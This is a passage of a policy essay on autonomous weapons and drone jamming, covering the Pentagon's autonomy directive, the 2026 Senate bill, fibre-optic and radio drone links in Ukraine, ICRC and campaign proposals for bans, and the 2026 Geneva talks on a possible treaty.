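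Designers must also include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity appropriate to the harm that a mistaken attack or outside interference could do. This protection matters more when people exercise their judgment before launch, because the weapon's settings are then the main form of control. Anyone who can change the settings can change what the weapon attacks, and no operator is watching to notice the change.

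A modified version of a previously approved weapon needs a new senior review if the countermeasures it is expected to face, or its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings, differ substantially from those in the first review. Once a weapon is in use, the armed services must watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing.

This is a sensible rule, but it will be difficult to follow if defences against jamming go out of date as fast as Swope expects. The directive requires tests to confirm that AI-based weapons can be reprogrammed quickly, but after a substantial software change, three senior officials may have to review the weapon again. If the military need is urgent, those officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. They would have an obvious reason to do so if jamming suddenly disabled a large part of a drone fleet.

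The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, and it gives laser-guided and wire-guided munitions as examples. The Pentagon evidently saw no need for rules on autonomy when a person is steering. This exclusion would seem to cover a drone that a pilot flies into a target through a fibre-optic cable. But the exclusion depends on manual guidance, so a cabled drone should not qualify if its software picks the target. The directive also excludes mines, which makes them an awkward precedent for autonomous weapons.

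### The 2026 revision and the Senate's bill

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to make it and called for annual reviews afterward. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) listed the memorandum's aims, including faster adoption of AI, "robust, steerable, controllable" systems and clear accountability under the chain of command, but did not explain how a weapon that nobody can contact would be steerable.

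Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected a week later. In a letter of 12 June, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could weaken testing and reviews, and so lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. Gallego also argued that American forces depend on other countries for bases and overflight rights, and could lose both after a serious accident. An adversary might therefore try to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing American soldiers or local civilians. He asked how the Pentagon would guard against this, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

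His argument is a good reason to doubt that the need to withstand countermeasures always favours less review. A drone that is unaffected by jamming but can be tricked into attacking a friendly base may be worse than one that fails to arrive.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign of a revised directive. The Pentagon was still setting up its new command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a memo of 30 November with a series of deadlines, including one of 7 January for nominating a commander. The milestones she described did not include a new directive. This is only weak evidence that the directive had not been revised, because the Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine that year without telling the public. The 2023 directive is the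 latest public version, and it may or may not still be in force.

Congress was working on rules of its own. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, described the draft of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the existing reviews. It would also spell out more of what the phrase means:

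- Operators must be able to supervise a system and receive enough data to monitor it.
- The system must include ways to intervene in or end its operation.
- Fail-safe mechanisms must make manual control possible.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The committee accepted autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also wanted a database of failures and near misses. But its requirements are hard to reconcile with the idea that people can exercise all the necessary judgment before launch. A timer might count as a way to end an attack, and an operator who watches until the jamming starts might count as supervising it, but a timer doesn't give anyone manual control. The draft would rule out Horowitz's missile if read strictly, because nobody can override the missile once it has left the aircraft. A looser reading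 would add little to the directive except better records.

The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that these weapons work against adversaries who adapt. According to Liang, the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version was much shorter and left more to the Pentagon. It told the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind.

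The Senate committee's provisions had not become law when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) appeared on 17 November. Congress still had to agree on a joint text and pass it during a dispute over the defence budget. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether the bill would support the new command. No final text or vote had been reported by then, so it was still unclear whether the rules on human judgment would become law.

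If the provisions fail, Congress may soon take them up again. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Jack Reed, who introduced much of the autonomy language with Chris Coons, is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### When the scene changes after launch

The obvious objection to relying on judgment before launch is that the scene can change between the commander's decision and the weapon's attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gave the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks. Aircraft spotted the formation 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to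 the group. If they do and the attack breaks the law, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

Under the directive, the drones might have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous weapons on the way, with no change in their software. But the new classification alone would not make the attack wrong. An enemy tank is still a military target when it leaves its formation, and if only enemy tanks are in the area, the commander's judgment still holds. It no longer holds if a tank has stopped beside an ambulance or its crew is trying to surrender.

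Some facts change slowly enough for a commander to judge them in advance. A commander can often establish that a warship belongs to the enemy, or that a stretch of sea has no fishing boats, and expect this to remain true for the next half hour, but cannot predict who will be standing beside a vehicle in a town. The argument for exercising judgment before launch is therefore most convincing on Horowitz's cleaner battlefields, and much less convincing for weapons that attack people.

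Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that no one ever fully controls an outcome. That is true, but circumstances have very little time to change during a bullet's flight. A better reply is to tighten the weapon's settings until what the commander knows is likely to stay true throughout the attack.

Choosing settings before launch avoids the trade-off between control and resistance to jamming, but tighter settings make a drone less useful. A drone that must stay away from farmland cannot stop tanks that cross a farm, and one that may attack only at night cannot help during the day. An adversary who works out the limits can move when the drone is not allowed to attack, or park tanks among tractors on a farm. A live operator could sometimes tell the tanks from the tractors and attack anyway.

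### Weapons that are semi-autonomous only by doctrine

The other main objection concerns weapons that can do more than their users currently allow. Just Security described the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target. So a weapon that could plausibly operate autonomously was reportedly being used semi-autonomously because of its design and operating procedures.

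Such a limit may not last under pressure. If jamming starts to defeat every attack that needs operator approval, a commander whose weapons carry capable software will want to let it choose targets. The decision may come during a losing battle, when nobody has much time to study the area or write a careful target profile, and the whole case for judgment before launch depends on that preparation.

The directive offers some protection. It normally requires the senior reviews for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and it bars commanders from using or modifying a weapon in ways that require approval without getting it. But a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which it is "intended" to function as an autonomous one. A weapon that is able to function autonomously could therefore avoid the reviews if the official intention is not to use that ability.

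Outsiders have little chance of checking how the Pentagon applies the rule. Human Rights Watch noted that a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. In 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

Defenders can fairly reply that armed forces control every weapon partly by doctrine. A rifle can shoot a civilian as easily as a soldier, and only training, orders and the threat of punishment prevent it. However, a soldier who ignores those rules does so one shot at a time and may face objections from the people nearby, whereas one new setting could change how hundreds of drones choose targets.

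A technical lock would be harder to ignore than an order, but it would defeat the purpose of Swope's two-mode weapon. An armed force could instead require a senior officer's approval before a unit turns on the autonomous mode, and have the weapon record the change. The Senate committee's proposed records of target selection would also help, since investigators might then be able to tell whether a person or the software had picked the target.

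## The case for keeping a person connected until impact

Supporters of a live link would rather counter jamming directly, since rules on who may turn on a weapon's autonomous mode don't stop the jamming that makes a unit want to use it. They argue that resilience to jamming and human control conflict only if the link is weak, so armed forces should strengthen the link before they let software choose targets.

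People on both sides of this argument call the link a "tether". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes it as the one critical weakness that all of today's unmanned systems share, while Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, treats it as something American forces need. Schwencke's article appeared under the line that the preference for a human on the loop "is more than a normative one". On this view, supervision has military as well as moral value.

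### What a live link is worth to a commander

An essay in War on the Rocks defends human involvement partly on the grounds that human thinking and moral judgement make weapons safer and more accurate. It uses the example of Aegis, a warship defence system from the 1970s that can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. Aegis has four levels of autonomy, and a commander can choose a different one for each kind of threat, depending partly on where the ship is. A commander whose drones have a working link has a similar choice. But an Aegis crew is on the same ship as the system, so the example illustrates the value of that choice but is not evidence that a drone's link can survive.

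Ukraine's interceptor drones are better evidence because their pilots depend on a link. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, notes that a pilot can watch the target and adapt as it moves. This helps against low, slow attack drones, which radar-based systems can struggle to follow. One Ukrainian brigade claims that interceptor drones now bring down a third of the Russian air targets destroyed over the country. The brigade specialises in this work and has an interest in promoting it, but even a much lower figure would be impressive for weapons that cost $1,000 to $5,000 each.

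*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, found that people in Ukraine still control lethal decisions, while AI mainly speeds up analysis, navigation and terminal guidance. So armies under enormous pressure to automate have kept people involved so far, though this may reflect the limits of the software as much as any military advantage of supervision.

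Supervision may also have diplomatic value. "Responsible Autonomy Is an American Advantage", a commentary that ran alongside RealClearDefense's *Is NATO Ready To 'Fight Tonight' With Tomorrow's Tech?*, argues that allied governments face close scrutiny at home and want weapons that keep people in control. That gives exporters a good reason to care about human control, but strict limits set before launch might satisfy some allies.

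### Ways to keep the link

Designers can strengthen a link in several ways, and can combine most of them.

| Method | Video | Approving or calling off an attack | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Continuous | Possible until the cable breaks | Less payload and agility; range depends on the spool |
| Frequency-hopping digital radio | Continuous unless jamming is too strong | Possible while the signal lasts | Dearer electronics; frequent updates |
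| Directional radio | Continuous while the antenna points the right way | Possible while the signal lasts | Harder to use on the move; hills still block it |
| Relayed radio | Continuous over hills and longer distances | Possible while the relay survives | Another aircraft to buy, fly and perhaps lose |
| Satellite and ground links together | Depends on capacity | Possible while one route works | Heavier, dearer equipment; reliance on outside providers |
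| Low-bandwidth approval | Occasional still pictures | Possible, with a delay | More onboard software; older information |

### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass thread behind it, about as thin as a human hair. The thread carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back, so there is no radio signal to jam, and a defender has to stop the drone physically. The pilot still finds the target, chooses it and steers the drone into it, which makes this the clearest case of a weapon that resists jamming without choosing its own targets.

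Molloy dates the first documented use of fibre-optic drones to 7 March 2024, when Serhiy Beskrestnov, the consultant who described a captured autonomous drone to the BBC, identified Russian drones controlled by cable. Ukrainians had copied them a week later, partly because they already knew the idea. One manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, but that 500 metres of cable cost $1,000.

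At that price, the cable for a 20-kilometre flight would have cost $40,000, more than one of Russia's long-range Shahed attack drones, at about $35,000. This explains the slow start. During 2024 and 2025, production of the fibre grew from almost nothing. The price must have fallen a long way, since both armies now use cables of about that length on drones they do not expect to get back.

In January 2026 these drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres. Later reports describe flights of 40 to 50 kilometres, and Russia is reportedly working towards 65. The longest figures come from individual cases and don't represent normal performance, but even the typical range compares well with radio. A soldier told Molloy that his unit's modified camera drones could fly 15 kilometres out and 15 back, given luck and no jamming.

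The number of drones that fly on cables is harder to establish. Around Pokrovsk, one of the most heavily contested parts of the front, so much discarded fibre covers the ground that it wraps around the running gear of vehicles and can stop them within 100 metres. This suggests heavy use in that sector but does not show what share of drones use cables across the whole front. Kostiuk and colleagues overstate the change when they write that the cabled drone made the electronic arms race obsolete in 2024. They also describe electronic warfare as a continuous contest, and one of Molloy's interviewees said that radio-controlled drones were still relevant.

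A cable protects the link, but its spool is heavy, so the drone carries a smaller payload and turns less easily. The cable can also catch on trees. In overgrown parts of Russia's Kursk region, Russian pilots had to fly much more slowly to protect it. This made the drones easier to hit, and Ukrainian soldiers spotted some of them and shot them down.

The cable also lets a pilot fly a drone down a corridor or into a basement, where radio would not work. The pilot still has video when the drone drops behind a hill, which is where Azhnyuk said radio pilots lose it.

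Pilots also use cabled drones for ambushes. They land the drone, watch through its camera and take off again when a vehicle or a person appears. An anti-tank mine might destroy the first heavy vehicle to drive over it, whereas a pilot can let a bus go past. The pilot has to stay at the controls while waiting, but the army gets some of the effect of a mine and a person still decides what to attack.

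Cabled drones are still harsh weapons. One interviewee told Molloy that soldiers no longer have any respite in shelters where they used to be safe. A pilot with a clear picture can spare someone, but may still choose to attack.

### Tougher radio links

Early in the war, many drones sent their pilots analogue video. Anyone with a receiver tuned to the right frequency could see the picture and work out where the drone was heading. Newer digital links can hop between frequencies in a pattern that the drone and its operator share, which makes them harder to intercept or jam. Drone makers have also spread their links across more of the radio spectrum, and Molloy found that jammers along the front do not cover all of it.

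Molloy concluded that no technical advantage in this war had lasted without continuous modification, so an army that wants reliable radio links needs engineers who keep changing them. Anti-jamming equipment also makes each drone substantially more expensive.

A higher price can still be worth paying, because the cost of a successful attack is the price of a drone divided by the share of drones that succeed. For example, if a $600 drone succeeds one time in five, each success costs $3,000. If better radio equipment raises the price to $900 and the success rate to two in five, each success costs $2,250. The equipment saves money whenever it raises the success rate by a larger proportion than it raises the price.

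But terminal guidance is competitive on cost. Azhnyuk's company prices its module at about $70. If that module also raised the success rate to two in five, each success would cost $1,675. An army that considers only cost per hit, and not the chance to call off an attack, may prefer terminal guidance even when it could afford a better link.

Designers can also change the signal's route. A directional antenna concentrates the signal towards the drone, so jamming from other directions does less harm, but someone or something has to keep the antenna pointed at the drone. A relay aircraft can pass the signal over a hill. Molloy reports that such relays have kept Ukrainian units in contact under heavy jamming when equipment on the ground could not. But if several drones depend on one relay, an adversary can cut them all off by shooting it down.

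Satellites reach much farther, but Kostiuk and colleagues warn that Ukraine has relied heavily on a single commercial provider. Another risk they list is geofencing, which means a service may not work inside certain boundaries. They conclude that resilience comes from combining satellite and ground links. But they also found that Ukrainian designers now treat poor connections as normal and move more processing and decision-making towards the front. People with years of experience under jamming have improved their links without counting on them to work all the time. Their position is weaker than the claim that a good enough link removes the trade-off.

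### Approval over a very slow link

An operator who only approves or refuses an attack does not need live video. In low-bandwidth approval, the drone flies itself, finds a possible target and sends back a still picture. The operator replies yes or no, with proof that the reply is genuine.

Sending less data makes a radio link harder to jam because a transmitter has limited power. If it sends one thousandth as many bits each second, it can put a thousand times as much energy into each one, and the receiver can pick them out of much heavier noise.

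Getting an operator's approval over a low-bandwidth link delays an attack. The planners of DARPA's CODE programme, for instance, allowed for a link that could carry a 12-kilobyte picture in about two seconds. If jamming cut the link's capacity to a tenth, the picture would take about 19 seconds, during which a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would cover 320 metres. By the time the operator approved the attack, the lorry might be passing a school. Low-bandwidth approval therefore works much better for targets such as parked vehicles and ships in open water than for traffic in a town.

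The operator also sees only what the software sends. If the software crops the picture tightly around a tank, the operator may never learn about the ambulance beside it. Because the drone has to find targets by itself, it already has most of what it needs to attack without permission, which brings back the problem of weapons that are semi-autonomous only by doctrine. Low-bandwidth approval has a much smaller public combat record than fibre-optic drones, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning.

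### Long distances and large numbers

A 50-kilometre cable cannot keep an operator connected to a drone that flies a thousand kilometres. Ukraine made about 30,000 long-range sorties in 2025, according to Molloy, and has tested drones at ranges of more than 3,000 kilometres. Supporters of a live link can reply that these attacks are mostly on refineries, depots and factories, which planners choose before launch, so the drone does not have to select a target. This is a good argument against letting software choose targets, but it gives up the demand that an operator stay connected until impact. Nobody can turn the drone around if, for example, a night shift arrives at the refinery after launch.

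Remote interceptors show that a live link can sometimes work over great distances. In the first confirmed interception of this kind, on 24 March 2026, remotely operated drones destroyed Shaheds during a large Russian attack. In April Fedorov said that Ukraine was expanding the technology and that operators could work hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away, in Kyiv, Lviv or abroad. These interceptors, however, fly over territory where Ukraine can build and repair its own communications, which it cannot do for a drone hunting vehicles far behind Russian lines.

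The number of drones also makes it hard to keep a person connected to each one. Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 a month on average in 2025, and could hardly give each a long cable and its own pilot.

One of Molloy's interviewees said that his unit often sends a single drone to destroy the jamming station before the others follow. If that works, a few drones with links that are very hard to jam can make ordinary radio usable for many more. Having operators give approval over a low-bandwidth link would also let each of them handle more drones.

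Even in air defence, where the argument from numbers is strongest, pilots are still central. A member of a brigade that uses 14 types of interceptor told Molloy that success depends on pilots who can fly well and work with radar crews. He said that every producer is working towards full autonomy but that "they are not there yet". This seems to conflict with the claim that Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can already find and destroy drones without approval, unless the Octopus is an exception or he meant something more demanding by full autonomy. Either way, Ukraine has built a large interceptor force without waiting for software to replace pilots.

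### When the adversary goes after the operator

A control cable is useless if the operator is dead. Molloy describes drone operators as the most valuable asset on the battlefield and the first target, much as radio operators were in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. Crews already keep their antennas and ground stations away from themselves because an adversary can locate the signals. A cable to the drone removes one of those signals but does not hide the crew from a drone overhead.

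Supporters of a live link answer that operators should work farther from the front, as Fedorov wants. A fibre-optic drone could fit this plan too. Its cable has to end near the front, but equipment there could relay the video to a pilot in another city.

Each extra stage gives the adversary another place to break the connection. This is a practical problem for Ukraine's remotely controlled ground robots, which Kostiuk and colleagues still call experimental, partly because of communication failures. Moving the operator back makes sense only if the added stages are more likely to keep working than the crew is to survive at the front. Where units lose most of their operators in a week, even a fairly unreliable network might meet that condition.

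A shared network would also let a second operator take over when the first is killed or loses contact. This is realistic while a drone is still searching, since the replacement has time to study the scene, but much less so during the final dive, when the new operator may have only three seconds to understand what is on the screen.

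## The case for prohibiting weapons that people cannot control

An operator who loses the picture just before impact, or takes over from a dead colleague with three seconds left, cannot judge much. Supporters of a live link treat this as a fault in the link, while critics of autonomous weapons think it may be a reason not to attack at all.

Supporters of a prohibition argue that if jamming makes it impossible to control a weapon in some place, an armed force may not use the weapon there. It can wait, send something else or give up the attack. A pilot who cannot tell through cloud whether a convoy is carrying soldiers or refugees may not bomb it and blame the cloud, and supporters apply the same reasoning to jamming. In their view, military need does not lift this restriction, because states wrote the law of war for armies that badly want to win.

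### Three rules for every strike

The argument depends on three rules of the law of war, which lawyers also call international humanitarian law.

- **Distinction** requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
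- **Precautions** include doing everything feasible to check the target, choosing weapons and methods that spare civilians, and cancelling or suspending an attack once it becomes clear that it would break the other two rules.

Applying these rules requires information about the particular strike. In the earlier example, a commander sent a drone to search five kilometres of road for tanks. Distinction requires someone to know whether the object on the road is a tank or a bulldozer. Proportionality also depends on what is nearby, since the same tank may be lawful to attack in a field but not outside a crowded clinic. The drone's target profile describes the tank but not the clinic. The duty to cancel is of little use if the link is down and nobody can learn that something has gone wrong.

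The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that, since users cannot know what an autonomous weapon will strike, they must judge in advance whether every strike it could make would be lawful. This judgement must cover the whole area and the whole time the weapon is active, allowing for changes that users could reasonably foresee. Instead of judging a single strike, a commander who releases the tank-hunting drone must judge possible strikes on everything that might resemble a tank, anywhere on the road, for 40 minutes. The ICRC thinks users can do this only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

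Wood set a lower standard for such limits, accepting that a commander might knowingly risk hitting a bulldozer. The ICRC requires any possible strike to comply with the law. Read literally, that may be too strict, since soldiers who approve each strike also make honest mistakes, and the law does not treat every mistake as a violation. But a commander who knows that the drone confuses tanks with bulldozers, and sends it past a building site anyway, would find it hard to call hitting a bulldozer there an honest mistake.

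A commander who expects jamming has to consider, before launch, whether another weapon would put fewer civilians at risk, because the choice of weapon is itself one of the precautions. Defenders of autonomy might argue that the rule on precautions requires only what is "feasible", so nobody has to watch the target if jamming makes that infeasible. But the rules on distinction and proportionality make no such allowance.

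That comparison can also favour the drone. If the only alternative is an artillery barrage, which nobody can call off either, an autonomous weapon with a narrow target profile might be the more careful choice. So the three rules together do not ban every weapon that loses its link, but they do forbid a commander to launch one without knowing enough about the places and objects it could strike, even if the adversary has made that hard to find out.

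### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC wants states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC stressed to Al-Monitor (2026) that the organisation was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Its main example is a weapon whose software keeps learning after activation, because the weapon may no longer behave as it did when its makers tested it. The ICRC believes existing law may already prohibit such weapons as indiscriminate.

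It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight immediately becomes a protected person, but a sensor may not detect the change. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC said it was difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. It added that police forces might adopt them and that armed groups could acquire or modify them.

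Its proposed wording covers any autonomous weapon that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person triggers, or whose target profile represents people. This closely follows the definition in the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines. It does not cover an autonomous weapon that attacks a tank, even with a crew inside, because the weapon's target profile represents the tank.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would limit targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily transports soldiers before returning to civilian use. A drone could not determine from a description of the bus whether soldiers were on board.

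States would also have to limit how long a weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how much force it uses, and they could not use it where civilians or civilian objects are present. People would have to supervise it effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time. Where necessary, it would have to destroy or neutralise itself.

The ICRC says that armed forces mostly observe such limits already. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians. An operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time, with the notable exception of mines. The proposal would therefore change little for a ship's missile defences. But a strict reading of the supervision requirement would forbid a drone that searches a road under heavy jamming, because nobody supervises it as it moves through territory its users do not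 hold. A looser reading might accept a reliable timer and an empty area instead of supervision, which would bring the ICRC close to the supporters of judgment before launch.

The proposal does not cover autonomy in navigation or terminal guidance, so armed forces could keep much of what they now use against jamming. They would lose drones that hunt for people and a good deal of their freedom to let drones hunt for other targets.

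### Campaigners and a graded alternative

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants two bans and a set of restrictions. Like the ICRC, it would ban autonomous weapons that target people. According to Anews, it would also ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes the restrictions, under which states could use any other autonomous weapon only with meaningful human control.

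The tests of predictability and control overlap, because nobody can control the effects of a weapon they cannot predict. They differ for a simple weapon that works predictably but that its users cannot direct after launch. Suppose a drone attacks the first tank-sized source of heat it finds within 100 square kilometres. Its users understand how it works but have very little idea what it will hit. The ICRC could deal with this by limiting the area and duration of the attack, and might also argue that the weapon's effects are unpredictable. Campaigners can argue more simply for a ban, on the grounds that nobody meaningfully controls the attack. Their argument then depends on the definition of "meaningful", which states have argued about since 2013.

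Accountability matters more in the campaigners' version of the argument. The coalition Stop Killer Robots told delegates in Geneva, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), that responsibility can be meaningful only where people have meaningful control over the weapon. Wood would agree that responsibility depends on control, but thinks a commander who sets the limits has enough control to take the blame. Campaigners worry that a court or an army will then blame someone who had little influence over which vehicle the drone attacked, or will find that nobody was to blame.

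The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that a person must always keep three roles in an attack, although they reject any single level of control for all weapons. The person must be a fail-safe who catches the machine's mistakes, someone whom others can hold to account, and a moral agent, so that a person and not a machine decides to take a life.

A person can still serve as a fail-safe when software improves. Amoroso and Tamburrini grant, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons might one day make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average. But the weapons would still make different mistakes, including some that a person would easily have noticed. A person and a machine together may therefore avoid mistakes that either would make alone, which is a good answer to Azhnyuk's and Swope's claims about human error. This works only if the person has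 enough time and a clear enough view to notice the machine's mistakes.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's model requires a high level of human control over choosing and attacking targets by default. States could make exceptions for particular weapons and uses if they agreed by consensus that less control would still preserve all three roles. Defences that shoot down incoming rockets are an obvious candidate, since diplomats have rarely objected to them. A weapon that circles for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars is a harder case, because civilians may move into the area during that time. The ICRC would accept the radar as a target and limit how long and over what area the weapon could search, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a high level of control until states had agreed to less.

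So their model puts the burden of proof on whoever wants an exception, and jamming alone would not justify one. A practical problem is that if exceptions need consensus, a single government could block even a sensible one, for example to deny a rival a defence the rival relies on.

### The elements that states adopted in Geneva

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group of governmental experts adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" by consensus. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented them the following week, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements are not binding, but states could use them to write an instrument. The group left open what kind of instrument that would be.

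Before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record how the group understood its characterisation of autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations machine transcript, the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. Delegates had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them. A test based on capability is stricter than the American directive, under which the need for senior review can depend on how officials intend to use a weapon. The two are much closer on target groups, because In den Bosch likewise said that a "specific group of targets" must be one that people have picked out themselves, not just a class of target.

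The central requirement is human judgement and control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. During the final session, delegates discussed changing the word order to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns. Greece also preferred the older wording, but said it could accept the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. The wording matters because an engineer could describe a drone's own software as a form of control.

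Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), listed the measures that the draft then contained for putting this into practice. They included a responsible chain of command and three measures that bear directly on a weapon's design.

The December draft mentioned limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon may carry out by itself. These limits keep working when the link fails, as long as the weapon can still determine its position and the time. A limit on the number of engagements is especially useful for a reusable bomber, because one bad target profile could otherwise cause a series of wrong strikes.

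Under the December wording, the system could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. A drone that lost track of the tanks it was sent to attack could therefore not switch to lorries on its own, even if they were easier to find. A person could still change the target over a working link, but under jamming the original mission would have to remain unchanged.

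The December draft asked states to ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a weapon that shuts itself down after 40 minutes would satisfy the clause even if jamming kept anyone from reaching it in the meantime. A remote off-switch gives people more control while the link works, though an adversary may try to use it too.

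Under the December draft, states "should" do all three, whereas its prohibitions were absolute. The draft also called for states to limit autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The restriction to military objects was gone by July, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored in a stricter form, covering only objects that are military objectives by nature.

The text kept changing until the end. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before adoption. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. In Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the organisation named Russia and the United States among the states that had weakened the text. The three measures are not on its list of losses, which suggests that they survived in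 some form. The losses were nonetheless considerable:

- The text no longer refers to the design and development of these weapons.
- The words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability are gone. The December draft had not contained them, but the July draft had.
- The scope narrowed from all of international law to humanitarian law, leaving out human rights law.
- States no longer have to give regard to ethical considerations.

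The first of these cuts is odd, given the rules that remain. Nobody can deactivate a weapon in the field unless a designer gave it that ability years earlier, and a time limit works only if the software is written to apply it. An engineer could infer these duties from the rules on use, but a clause on design would have made them much harder to overlook. Losing predictability matters too, although the chair said the elements still require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which partly overlaps with it. Traceability would also have helped investigators establish why a drone struck one vehicle and not another.

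States interpret even the surviving parts differently. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgement do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier. It also said that the text creates no new legal standards, and that clauses with the word "must" only restate each state's existing obligations. Türkiye is not a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that sets out the three rules in detail.

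Türkiye's reading, that the elements do not require constant control, is plausible. A requirement for an operator to stay connected until impact would make little sense alongside a clause that accepts self-deactivation, and the elements describe weapons that by definition work without an operator's intervention. But the same reading would let a state count an approval given in the morning as human control over a whole day's search, unless the limits on target, area and time are tight. The elements give no figures for these limits.

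### A mandate without the word "negotiate"

The group passed its work to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them parties to the Convention. By September, Human Rights Watch reported 76, including 70 parties. Those 70 are a majority of the Convention's 128 parties, but that is not enough because the parties decide by consensus.

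Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International wanted to move even faster and had asked for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Russia had said in September that it wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

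The conference reached the compromise early on Saturday 21 November. Anews reported that the experts' new mandate runs until 2028 and lets them recommend the instrument's legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

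Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both the praise and the criticism are fair, because states have agreed for the first time to produce an instrument rather than just discuss one, but any government that dislikes binding rules can still block them in 2028.

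Supporters of a treaty could also pursue it through the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. States negotiated the ban on anti-personnel mines outside the Convention for much the same reason. In October, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee backed a call to negotiate. Russia has said that taking the subject to other forums would be counterproductive.

### Whether existing law is enough

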